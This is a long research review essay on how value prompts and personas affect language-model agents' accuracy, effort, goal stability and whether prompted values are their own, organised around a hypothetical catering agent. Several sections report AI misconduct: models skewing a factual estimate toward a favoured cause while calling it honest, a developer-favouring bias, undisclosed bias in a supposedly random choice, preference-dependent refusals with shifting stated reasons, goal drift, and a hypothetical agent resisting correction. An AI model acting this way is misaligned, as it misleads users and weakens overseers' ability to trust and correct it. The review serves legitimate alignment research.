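Most evidence on how describing a model in its prompt affects its accuracy comes from studies of personas. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions with known answers, in subjects including mathematics, law and biology. Some prompts described the model as an expert in the subject, while others gave it a name, such as Gustavo, or a preference, such as "Your favorite color is green."

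Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Irrelevant details, such as names and colours, did more damage, with drops of up to almost 30 percentage points. To measure robustness, Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result for any of twelve names or six colours and subtracted the result without a persona. The difference was significant in 14% to 59% of the tasks. In a few tasks it was positive, meaning every irrelevant persona did better than no persona.

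Taking the worst of twelve results exaggerates the harm, since the lowest of twelve scores would usually fall below the baseline even if names had no effect. But the average drop for names and colours was also significant in a separate analysis of all the results, so picking the worst score can't explain all of the harm. Larger models were not more robust.

The researchers also tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect the quality of their answers. In another test, the models first answered without a persona and then revised their answers with one. These remedies improved robustness only in the two largest models, which have 70 billion parameters or more, and made smaller models worse. A company that adds "This must not affect the quality of your work" to its value prompt should therefore check whether the sentence helps.

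Of these personas, the colour prompt is the most relevant to the catering agent because it gives the model a preference that has no bearing on the question, just as concern for animals has no bearing on the total of a bill. If giving a model a favourite colour can make it worse at arithmetic, giving it a value might too. The placebo in the coding experiment did little harm overall, but that experiment used a much newer model and a much longer task, so the harm from irrelevant text may depend on the model and the length of the task.

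### Personality traits and reasoning

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed models' personality traits without using prompts. They found neurons whose activity differed between text typical of a high level of a trait, such as extraversion, and text typical of a low level, and then strengthened or suppressed those neurons. They steered the models toward high and low levels of each of the Big Five traits and tested them on six benchmarks. Four of the models, from different developers, had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

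All ten personalities raised average accuracy by 10.9 to 15.1 points on IFEval, a test in which a program checks whether a response obeys instructions about its form. They all lowered accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and low extraversion lowered it by 39.5 points. Mathematics scores often fell too. In a comparison of Qwen models of different sizes, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion.

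A trait and its opposite both improved instruction-following and harmed reasoning. The content of a personality can't explain an effect that all ten personalities share. Altering neurons may itself disturb the model's reasoning, and changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this. The differences between high and low levels of a trait are better evidence that personality has an effect, and these were also considerable, averaging about 12 points for openness and for extraversion. A value prompt doesn't change any neurons, so these results are a reason to test whether it harms reasoning, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

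### Deeper content and broken instructions

Expert roles in ordinary prompts had the opposite effect on instruction-following. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except that one left out the role. For example, the model was told to write a hospital guideline on heart failure, either as a cardiologist or with no role. They added the same constraints to both versions, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences, and used a program to check whether the responses met them.

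The table shows the change in percentage points when the prompt included the role. A language model rated expert depth, meaning how far the response went beyond a generic explanation to show an expert's priorities and awareness of difficult cases.

| Model | Expert depth | Meeting the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +19.8 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +18.5 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +19.6 | −27.1 |
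| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

Depth increased in seven of the eight models, though only slightly in Llama, and all eight broke more constraints. In one example, the user wanted a method for detecting sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a standard procedure for making predictions from data. When told to act as a data scientist, it also warned that the usual treatment, large amounts of fluid, can cause dangerous swelling in an injured brain.

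The largest Qwen model judged depth and also took part in the experiment. But judges from three other model families also found a gain in depth, and three people who rated a sample agreed with the Qwen judge about as well as with each other. The loss in constraint-following doesn't depend on a judge. Even after adjustment for answer length, the odds of meeting the constraints with a role were about an eighth of the odds without one.

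This could be a trade-off, since a model in the role of a cardiologist may give more weight to medical detail than to a rule about commas. The losses were largest for constraints on the content of the text and smaller for rules about its form, which fits a conflict between detail and rules. But the table makes this less convincing as a general explanation, because Claude lost 17 points and Llama 30 with almost no measured gain in depth.

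An experimenter could test whether the models had lost the ability by keeping the role and either telling the model that the constraints matter most or giving it a finished text and asking it only to remove the commas. If the model does this as well in the cardiologist role as it does by default, the ability is intact. Ji and colleagues compared a role with no role, so an irrelevant phrase of the same length might have caused some of the same loss.

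Several differences could explain the contrast between Ji and colleagues' results and Chen and colleagues'. Chen and colleagues altered neurons in small models to produce personality traits, whereas Ji and colleagues used prompts to assign professional roles to mostly newer models. Users had also chosen these roles to suit the tasks, which gave the models a reason to concentrate on substance. Han, Lim and colleagues' study of internal activity found that part of the mechanism behind a prompted value made models more inclined to follow instructions. A value prompt could therefore either help or harm an agent's attention to a nut allergy in the order.

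### Stable scores and ignored prompts

A value prompt may leave an agent's ability intact because it has little effect on the agent. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a link between stable ability and weak prompt effects in models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model earns a reward whenever its final answer is correct. It compared one model's accuracy under 16 personas on 500 competition mathematics problems, before and after different kinds of training.

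| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Consistency in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 3.19 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 3.06 |
| The same rewards, with varied personas in training | 41.0% | 48.6% | 3.41 |

Rewarding correct answers made the worst persona less harmful to accuracy but slightly weakened the model's role-play. To explain this, Oh and colleagues propose that a persona shifts the style of the model's reasoning. In their account, the rewards strengthen styles that tend to produce correct answers, whichever persona they suit, so styles that lead to errors become rare. Adding varied personas to the training narrowed the gap between the best and worst personas and improved role-play, so a model doesn't have to ignore its persona to keep its accuracy steady.

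Some of the accuracy lost under these personas may also come from the model playing them faithfully. The researchers included personas with different levels of education, and a model that faithfully plays a young child should fail at competition mathematics even if it still has the ability. A value prompt doesn't imply that the character is bad at the task, since someone who cares about animals can be excellent at arithmetic.

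In strategic tasks, a persona can fail to affect the result because the model doesn't translate it into decisions. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) tested 50 personas in a world-conquest game similar to Risk. Before the game, the language models set weights for rules of play, such as attacking only with at least twice the opponent's units, and software then chose moves according to these weights. The weights varied little when the models set them directly from the persona. When the models first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula converted the answers into weights, the personas differed more, and those of strategic thinkers tended to win more.

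The questionnaire improved the results by changing the models' strategy, without giving them any new skill. The advice in Liang and colleagues' value statements may have worked similarly. If the score stays the same under a shorter prompt, such as "You value novelty", the agent may be working as well as before with a new priority, or it may never have connected novelty with the task. Experimenters therefore need to check that the agent's choices have changed before they treat a stable score as evidence that the value left its ability intact.

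### From personas to value prompts

An expert persona implies that the model has specialist knowledge, and the resulting gains may come from the model using knowledge it would otherwise leave out. A value prompt such as "You care about animals" implies no expertise, so there is little reason to expect it to produce deeper medical advice. The broken constraints are more relevant to value prompts, because a value also gives an agent something to attend to besides its explicit instructions. But a role such as cardiologist brings knowledge, habits and a writing style as well as priorities, and any of these could have caused the errors.

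A direct test would put a value prompt before tasks unrelated to the value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses suitable prompts based on descriptions of Schwartz's ten values. One begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and continues with a short definition. An experimenter could put each of the ten before the same mathematics problems, reading tests and formatting instructions, and compare the results with those for a placebo prompt. If the power and universalism prompts both lowered accuracy as much as the placebo did, the cause would be the added text, but if only one of them lowered it, the content of that value would matter.

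The closest existing evidence does not show whether value prompts leave an agent's ability intact. Nie and colleagues found no severe loss in knowledge or arithmetic after changing models' values, but they used training, not prompting. The coding experiment did use value prompts, but it measured the finished program, which depends on the method an agent chooses as well as on its skill. A further test could separate method from skill by having Liang and colleagues' agents all write the same kind of solver to a fixed specification, each with its value statement still in place.

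Such a test also has to be large, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that ability is intact. If an agent gets about 80% of 500 questions right with a value prompt and about 80% of another 500 right with a placebo, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly plus or minus 5 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 1 point would take about 12,000 questions per condition, or fewer if both conditions use the same questions. A 2-point drop would go unnoticed in the smaller test, but if a company's agent places 10,000 lunch orders a month, it would mean about 200 more faulty orders.

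## Whether a preferred outcome makes the agent try harder

Suppose the catering agent always picks the better life for the hens when asked to compare two outcomes. We then know how it ranks them, but not whether it would read one more farm's records to bring the better one about. An outcome motivates an agent if the prospect of it leads the agent to do more to achieve it, even when the task doesn't ask for a comparison. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about his research, Christopher Ackerman argues that people show they value one thing over another by working harder for it. A model can't work harder for an outcome in the paired choices that researchers use to fit utilities.

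We can describe the difference with a simple formula. An agent that has a motive chooses the effort e that maximises

p(e) · u − c(e)

where p(e) is the chance of getting the outcome, u is the weight the agent gives it, and c(e) is the cost of the effort. Models don't get tired, but a trained preference for short answers would make long work costly in this sense. In an invented example, careful work raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% and costs 1 unit. It is worthwhile if 0.2u is more than 1, so the agent works carefully when u is 8 or 20 but not when u is 2. If u is negative, the agent does best by failing. An agent with a ranking but no motive does the same work in all these cases.

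Almost all the experiments on this question concern default preferences, not value prompts. Some evidence suggests that models can look more caring in their rankings than in their behaviour. Abels and colleagues found that every model gave high weight to the environment in standard preference tests. The same models' choices in strategic games implied a much lower weight on the environment, and also less weight on their partners' payoffs.

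### Writing for a cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success leads to an outcome they prefer. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, choose between pairs of outcomes. Some outcomes saved a number of people of a given religion or country, or animals of a given species, and others were political policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted an average of 94% of the rest.

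The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

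The researchers made four more comparisons using the same tasks. The table shows how often the text written under the first condition won, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| High-ranked outcome against help for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 50.7% | 49.0% |
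| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference. More than half of the 8,400 pairs ended in a tie, and the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the rest (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage.

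By contrast, direct appeals for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations. For essays, the appeal was to "use the maximum care and effort available to you". Appeals made the failure reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. So the models had been using less than their full ability, and the judges could detect the improvement. But an appeal is an order to do better work, so the improvement doesn't show that an incentive could have the same effect.

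The harmful outcomes are a closer comparison because the prompts presented them in the same way as the preferred ones. One harmful outcome was funding for biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals, the models wrote worse texts for harmful outcomes than when the prompt mentioned no outcome. The models can therefore respond to the consequences of succeeding. However, Zhou and Ackerman had picked outcomes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the weaker texts may be partial refusals.

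### Objections to the null result

The low-ranked outcomes may have been too good to reduce effort. Many still involved saving a life, and a negative utility in this study only means that an outcome ranked below average. A model might do its best whether it would save one person or a thousand, like the agent in the invented example, which works just as carefully for an outcome worth 8 as for one worth 20. But appeals improved these models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. They also wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 people than with nothing at stake.

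Larger differences in utility didn't reliably increase the win rate either. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest rate, 57.3%, but *Do LLMs have desires* attributes this entirely to the policies. The models seem to have written worse texts for policies they ranked low, such as a national ban on abortion, rather than better texts for policies they favoured. This fits the result for harmful outcomes and suggests that aversion can reduce effort even if liking doesn't increase it. The explanation is tentative because the researchers proposed it after seeing which group stood out.

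A commenter on the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes in the same prompts had affected the work, and that in their reasoning traces the models treated the scenario as real much more often than they questioned it. A model trained to avoid helping with weapons may also do so in an obvious fiction, so the effect of harmful outcomes does not settle whether the models believed the scenario. The traces are better evidence, although a model can leave a suspicion out of its trace. When the researchers allowed reasoning in the essay task, the main result did not change.

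Ackerman first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but even a strong appeal for effort didn't raise the scores. On the programming test, LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7% of problems for a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% for a low-ranked one and 57.3% without an incentive. If models already do their best on such problems, an incentive cannot improve their work. The writing tasks are more informative because the models had room to improve on them.

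Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of desires that drive behaviour. The post also suggests that seemingly misaligned preferences are "likely not a safety concern". This doesn't follow, because a preference can affect people without making a model work harder, for example by changing the model's advice.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, the models then advised users which of two recipients to support. Each model's advice closely followed its own ranking, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When users wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

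The prompts didn't tell the models to follow their own preferences, although the prompt about pairs acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to. Choosing a recipient for a user is also very similar to choosing one in a preference test. These results therefore show that a model's preference ranking can affect its advice to users and where their money goes, but a model could give such advice without any motive.

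All five models also refused more often to advise on donations when they ranked the recipients low. In three models, the reasons for refusing also changed with the ranking. These models almost always said the choice was personal when refusing for the recipients they ranked highest, but cited their own neutrality in more than a quarter of refusals for those they ranked lowest. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that it depended on the recipient.

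The effect on task performance was much smaller. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the prompt said that a correct answer would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the two models that did better for preferred recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipient to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

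Slama and colleagues also compared each model's five most and five least preferred recipients in longer tasks that required tools, including computer security challenges. They found no significant differences, but the experiment was too small to detect weak effects.

They suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences during a task. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that are consistent enough to produce a ranking but too weak to affect what the models do. The reading test can't distinguish these explanations. It also isn't a good measure of effort, because the researchers kept reasoning to a minimum and a model that only answers yes or no has few ways to try harder.

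### Values that change an answer

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that models' default values can affect answers that should depend only on the facts. In one test, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. Money goes to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause.

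In one run, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. In the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, the estimate falls from 54 million to 48 million, then to 41 million, and then to a final answer of 36 million. The summary repeatedly describes the estimate as honest. A Qwen model given a different threshold wrote explicitly that it should aim for a number that supports the good cause.

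In another test, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, their developer, rather than in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. In a separate test, a group of friends asked for a random choice between two outings. Several models favored the outing they had rated higher, picking it more often than chance would explain, and they almost never told the friends this.

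The repeated giraffe calculations look like work towards a preferred outcome. But the estimate also decides where the money goes, so the model is choosing between causes as well as answering a question. Betley and colleagues infer the models' moral values from the shift in the same estimates. The result therefore shows that the cause mattered, but not that a separately measured ranking predicts effort.

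### Trying again to send money

An exploratory experiment in the appendix of the same paper measured persistence. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient named by the user, but the payment tool always returned an error. Betley and colleagues counted how many times a model tried before it gave up. They ran the task 50 times for each recipient and separately asked the models to rate how much they wanted each recipient to get a donation.

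All three models tried more often for some recipients than for others. The correlation between the number of attempts and liking for the recipient was 0.62 for Claude, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini. Claude and Gemini were most persistent when they could choose the recipient themselves. In 68% of these runs, Gemini kept trying until it reached the 300-turn limit, after about 149 attempts.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a preference can motivate an agent, but it is weak. With only about 15 recipients per model, the 95% interval for Claude's correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85, and the intervals for the other two models extend down to about zero. Betley and colleagues also excluded runs in which the model refused, to separate persistence from willingness to do the task at all. GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Trump campaign in 47 of 50 runs, so its average for that recipient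 is based on only three runs.

Changing the recipient may also change what counts as sensible behaviour. In one run, Claude tried three times to pay The Humane League, an animal charity, waiting longer between attempts. It then reported that no money had left the account and offered to keep trying. Stopping to ask is reasonable when handling someone else's money and doesn't show indifference to animals. A model might stop sooner when paying a political party because the payment seems riskier, whether or not it likes the party.

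### Why the experiments may disagree

The results could differ because the outcome depends on the model's work in different ways in the two tasks. After each failed payment, the model decides whether to continue or stop, and a successful attempt would send the money directly. Writing an essay involves no comparable decision, and the essay's effect depends on judges and a sponsor. A preference might influence a simple decision to try again without improving the many small choices of wording that make a good essay.

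The range of outcomes may also matter. The payment test included charities, political campaigns and the Chinese Communist Party, which GPT-5.5 refused to pay in 16 of 50 runs. If models gave up early on a few recipients they objected to, the number of attempts would correlate with how much they liked the recipient, even if they tried equally hard for all the others. The writing experiment suggests that models hold back for harmful causes but don't try harder for good ones. Repeating the analysis without the recipients that a model sometimes refused to pay would be a simple way to test this explanation.

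The experiments also used different models. Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of cost, while Betley and colleagues used three of the most capable models available at the time. More capable models might be better at connecting a task with its consequences, or their developers might have trained them differently.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving the same models both tasks and keeping the payment's recipient fixed. For example, the catering agent could repeatedly try to pay the office's usual caterer, while the prompt varies only what a sponsor will fund once the payment arrives. If the agent still made more attempts for outcomes it ranked higher, the recipient's riskiness couldn't explain the difference. Until someone runs such a test, the writing experiment gives better evidence on whether preferring an outcome increases effort, because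 it is larger and changes only the outcome.

### Reported motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a link between effort and preferences about the tasks themselves. Five older models, including GPT-4o, rated their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale from 0 to 100. When choosing between two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher. They also gave somewhat longer and better answers on tasks they had rated higher, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41 between ratings and overall performance, as judged by a language model.

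These correlations don't show that motivation improved the work, because the tasks also differed in difficulty. Task type explained 68% of the variation in the ratings. Counting from 1 to 1 billion, for example, is dull and practically impossible for a model to complete. When a commenter mentioned this study under Ackerman's post, Ackerman replied that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will perform.

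Nahum and colleagues also added one of ten short texts before the task. This is a better test of cause and effect because the task stays the same. Telling a model that trying hard was pointless because its effort would make no real difference reduced its effort and performance, as did describing the task as meaningless. Encouragement, rewards and threats consistently raised the models' reported motivation but had mixed effects on their work. For all the models except Llama, the threat of losing money worked better than the promise of earning it.

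So a text can change what a model reports about its motivation without improving its work. The discouraging texts did change the work, but the model may just have been obeying an instruction not to bother, as in the similar test of goal-directedness. One of the ten texts appealed to purpose, which comes closest to a prompted motive. But it was the same for every task, so it didn't give the model a value that only some outcomes would serve.

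### The missing test of a value prompt

No published experiment seems to have measured how hard an agent works for an outcome that serves a value given in its prompt. The "world-class" comparison shows that a few words about who the model is can improve its writing. But those words describe a skill and set a standard for the text, which "You care about animals" doesn't do.

The missing experiment could adapt Zhou and Ackerman's design. One version of the catering agent would have a system prompt saying that it cares about animals, and another would have the sentence about loving railway history. Each would write the same report comparing suppliers twice. In one case, a sponsor would fund pasture for 1,000 hens if the report won a competition, and in the other, the sponsor would fund the restoration of a steam locomotive. Judges who couldn't see the prompts would compare each agent's two reports.

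If the animal sentence only makes the agent more careful in general, its reports should improve for both outcomes, and the report for the hens should still win about half the time. If the agent tries harder when it can help hens, that report should win more often, and the railway-loving agent should write a better report for the locomotive. An experimenter would also need to ask each agent which outcome it prefers. If the animal sentence changed the agent's answer but not its reports, it would have changed how the agent ranks the outcomes without motivating it to work harder for the one it prefers.

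With 1,000 comparisons per prompt, not counting ties, the difference between the two agents' win rates would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. A value that doesn't improve a report might still make the agent try again after a failure, so the experimenter could then add the failing payment to the caterer and count attempts. If the agent made more attempts for the hens, that would show that the prompt had linked effort to the outcome, but the agent might be trying harder for the company that told it to care.

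## Whether a prompted value is the agent's own or a part it plays

Suppose the catering agent passes every behavioural test. It pays extra for the humane menu even when nobody at the company will notice, and it keeps doing so after being told that either menu is fine. A sceptic could still deny that the agent cares about animals. In her view, the company's sentence gave the agent the part of a character who cares about animals, and the agent plays it well.

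### The role-play argument

The sceptic can draw on *Role-Play with Large Language Models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). They discuss chatbots in general, not value prompts, but their account supports this argument:

1. A language model with a value prompt produces what a character with that value would probably say or do.
2. Playing a character who has a value is different from having the value.
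3. So a value prompt doesn't give the model the value.

The first premise follows from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue texts. If a text opens with a description of an assistant, the most plausible continuation is a reply that fits the description.

An agent can express a value it does not hold, as a generous actor does when playing a miser. Shanahan and colleagues apply this idea to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user in 2023 that it would probably put its own survival before his. They argue that the training data is full of human characters who want to live, and that the model produced what such a character might say. In their view, there was no entity behind the words that wanted to survive.

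They also argue that a language model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who studies one role in advance. Building on a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, they call the model a simulator and the characters it can produce simulacra. Many simulacra fit the opening of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out.

In the game of twenty questions, a person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot gives consistent answers without first choosing an object. If the user asks it to regenerate its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

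A value prompt may likewise leave several characters possible. "You care about animals" fits a vegan campaigner, a vet who eats meat and a farmer who is proud of her hens, and these three would order different lunches. An experimenter could rerun the agent's choice a hundred times from the point just before it orders. If it ordered a vegan buffet in some runs and free-range chicken in others, the prompt would have narrowed the range of characters without determining a single one. An agent with a reasoning trace could avoid this variation by writing down beforehand how much extra it will pay for well-kept hens, just as a chatbot can play twenty questions properly if it first makes a hidden note of the object.

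### Whether the default values are a part too

The sceptic's argument may also apply to the agent's default values. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot has no authentic voice beneath its characters and that "it is role-play all the way down". If so, the agent's default concern for price also belongs to a character, the helpful assistant. The sceptic can then still say that the model has no values, but not that the prompt hides its real ones.

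Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to models with only pre-training, and thought it unclear how far it applies after further training. Marks and colleagues apply a similar account to finished assistants and consider what might lie behind the Assistant character. In their operating-system view, the model is a simulation engine without aims, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the character. In the opposite view, the model is like an alien creature, a "shoggoth", that wears the Assistant as a mask and has aims of its own. In the router view, which lies between these two, training has produced a simple mechanism that switches between characters to serve some end, such as keeping users engaged.

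If the operating-system view is right, nothing behind the catering agent's character could overrule its concern for animals. If the shoggoth view is right, the agent might order humane menus for years and stop once they no longer served the model's own aims. Good behaviour in tests would then be a weaker guide to future orders.

Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. Outside a dialogue, trained models mostly write like models that have only been pre-trained. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats, without the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as part of a file from a programming tool. A model with stable hidden aims would probably show more signs of them in such cases.

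Another of their experiments complicates this. A user announces a coin flip. On heads, the model should calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails, it should write a program for poisoning a city's water. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's lines, not the Assistant's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it also favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas the same model before post-training usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Preferences from training therefore affected text that the Assistant character was not supposed to be writing.

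An experimenter could repeat this test with a value prompt, letting the coin decide between a free-range farm and a battery farm. If the prompt's sentence about animals made the free-range outcome more likely, the prompted value would affect more than the character's lines. That wouldn't prove the model held the value, because it might only be writing a story that suits its main character.

### When playing the part means placing the order

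An actor who plays a poisoner harms nobody because the poison is a prop, but the catering agent spends real money. If its part leads it to pay $40 more for eggs from well-kept hens, the company loses $40 and the farm gains a sale. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play affects the world, the distinction between really acting for oneself and only playing at it "starts to look a little moot". They point out that a user tricked by an agent into sending money would take little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a role.

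Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, turns this point into a standard for choosing which systems to use. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral understanding, and asks whether they reliably behave much as a human moral agent would, including by responding to morally relevant facts, accepting correction and giving explanations that people can assess. By this standard, a part the agent plays in every choice is as good as a priority. Playing such a part also satisfies most of the functional definition of caring.

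The sceptic can reply that the part may be narrow. Someone who cares about animals would also notice the glue traps in the storeroom, but the agent might play an animal lover only when it orders food, a setting in which such characters often appear in its training data. It might then buy floor cleaner without checking whether the maker tests on rabbits. It might also drop the part easily, for example when a user tells it to stop pretending, or after a month of orders in which only price mattered.

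A value can belong to an agent without belonging to its model, much as a company can have a policy that none of its employees would follow at home. The agent consists of a model, its instructions and the software that connects them, so deleting the sentence that states the value changes the agent, as retraining the model would. The effect disappears when the company deletes the sentence, but that doesn't prove the value was never the agent's own. The sceptic is right that the value isn't the model's own, since the same model can be given a conflicting value in its next conversation.

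This comparison is limited, because retraining a model requires access to its weights, while anyone who can add text to an agent's input can work against its value prompt. How easily other text can displace the value therefore matters to both sides.

### Three philosophical accounts

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to want something or care about it. On Daniel Dennett's interpretationist account, roughly, a system has a desire if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that desire. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. If "it wants to spare the hens" predicts the agent's orders better than "it buys whatever has a green label", then on this account the agent wants to spare the hens. Once the company deletes the sentence, the prediction fails and the desire is gone, but it was real until then. Brophy uses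 the stance more cautiously, as a way to predict behaviour and not as a discovery about what the system is.

Eric Schwitzgebel gives a dispositional account of attitudes, in which having an attitude means fitting a typical profile of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Someone who wants hens to live well will tend to pay for it, think about it when choosing a farm, and feel disappointed when a farm turns out to be cruel. If a person fits the profile only partly, there may be no simple answer to whether they have the attitude. An agent with a value prompt might have the tendencies to act but none of the feelings.

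On this account, it makes more sense to ascribe the tendency to favour humane menus to the agent with its prompt in place than to the model alone. The model would favour humane menus if a company added the sentence to its prompt, but it would just as readily ignore animals if a company told it to. If we said that the model already had the first tendency, we would have to say that it had the second too.

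Harry Frankfurt distinguishes caring from merely wanting. A person can want an ice cream for a minute and then forget about it. If she cares about something, she identifies with it and counts its gains and losses as her own. She also wants to go on caring, and would try to revive her concern if she noticed it fading. For the catering agent, we would ask whether it does anything to keep the value, for instance by correcting itself when its orders start to depart from it.

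| Account | What the agent needs | A value that disappears with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Choices that the desire reliably predicts | A real desire while the prompt is in place |
| Schwitzgebel | Enough of the typical tendencies to act, think and feel | At most a partial fit, which ends with the prompt |
| Frankfurt | Identification with the value and a commitment to keeping it | No caring, unless the agent would try to keep the value |

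When Liang and colleagues' coding agents could edit their value statements, they turned them into notes on the task, so they did poorly by Frankfurt's standard. But a company may not want an agent that meets this standard. The more committed an agent is to keeping its value, the more it might resist when the company wants to change that value. Such resistance would make the agent less corrigible, or open to correction, and corrigibility is one of Brophy's criteria for a trustworthy system.

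### Goal drift in long runs

The role-play account suggests that a prompted value may weaken even while the prompt stays in place. According to Shanahan and colleagues, a prompt describes its character only briefly, and the rest of the conversation can extend or overwrite the description. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift, a similar effect in which an agent tends to move away from its original goal over time.

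In one experiment, four models released in 2024 each acted as a portfolio manager for a fictional firm, buying and selling shares over a series of simulated quarters. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Such a goal is narrower than a value prompt because it defines the whole job, but like a value prompt, it leaves the individual choices to the agent.

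In the first set of runs, the agent received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit. None of them directly ordered it to change its goal. Arike and colleagues scored drift as

drift = φ_baseline − φ_test

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its original goal. If it invests 80% this way without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2. Negative results count as zero.

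When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits. The drift almost disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the competing one. The catering company can't use this remedy, because it wants the agent to consider animals alongside price and punctuality.

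Some of this drift is consistent with a strong goal. Some of the emails came from the firm's employees and stakeholders, and an agent that wanted to serve the firm could have taken them as evidence that it had changed its mind. In the catering case, a dozen staff emails complaining about the price of lunch would be a good reason to reconsider the surcharge. To distinguish a weak goal from reasonable deference, an experimenter could have the pressure come from people with no authority over the agent, such as a salesman for the cheaper caterer.

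A second set of runs tested whether agents could return to a goal after setting it aside. The agent had to pursue profit until the firm reached a certain size, then go back to reducing emissions. Arike and colleagues used the stronger prompt in all these runs and extended the profit phase to as many as 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, before observing ten more quarters. In 240 runs with this design, some with added pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never showed drift in its purchases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. All the models drifted more by failing to sell old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

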